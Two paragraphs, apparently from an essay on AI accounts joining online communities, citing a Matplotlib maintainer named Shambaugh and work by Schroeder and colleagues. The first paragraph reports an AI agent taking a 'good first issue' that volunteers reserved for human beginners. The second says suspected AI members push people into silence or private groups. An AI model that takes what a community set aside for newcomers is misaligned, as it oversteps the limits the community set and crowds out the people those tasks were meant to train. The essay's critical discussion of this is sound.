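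AI members can also use up what a community sets aside for beginners. The agent took a Matplotlib task that the volunteers had labelled "good first issue" and reserved for people new to the project. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and testing it than he would have spent making the change himself, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. Even an AI that does such tasks well leaves fewer of them for people, and a project without beginners will eventually run out of volunteers.

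The harm to trust doesn't depend on how the accounts behave. Schroeder and colleagues expect people who suspect that many members are AI to fall silent or move to private groups, and they think some operators would welcome being found out for that reason. They add that private groups can have better norms than public ones. But strangers can't read a private group before joining, the way future members could read MetaFilter. Newcomers would have to learn the group's norms after they arrived, from regulars with limited time to teach them.
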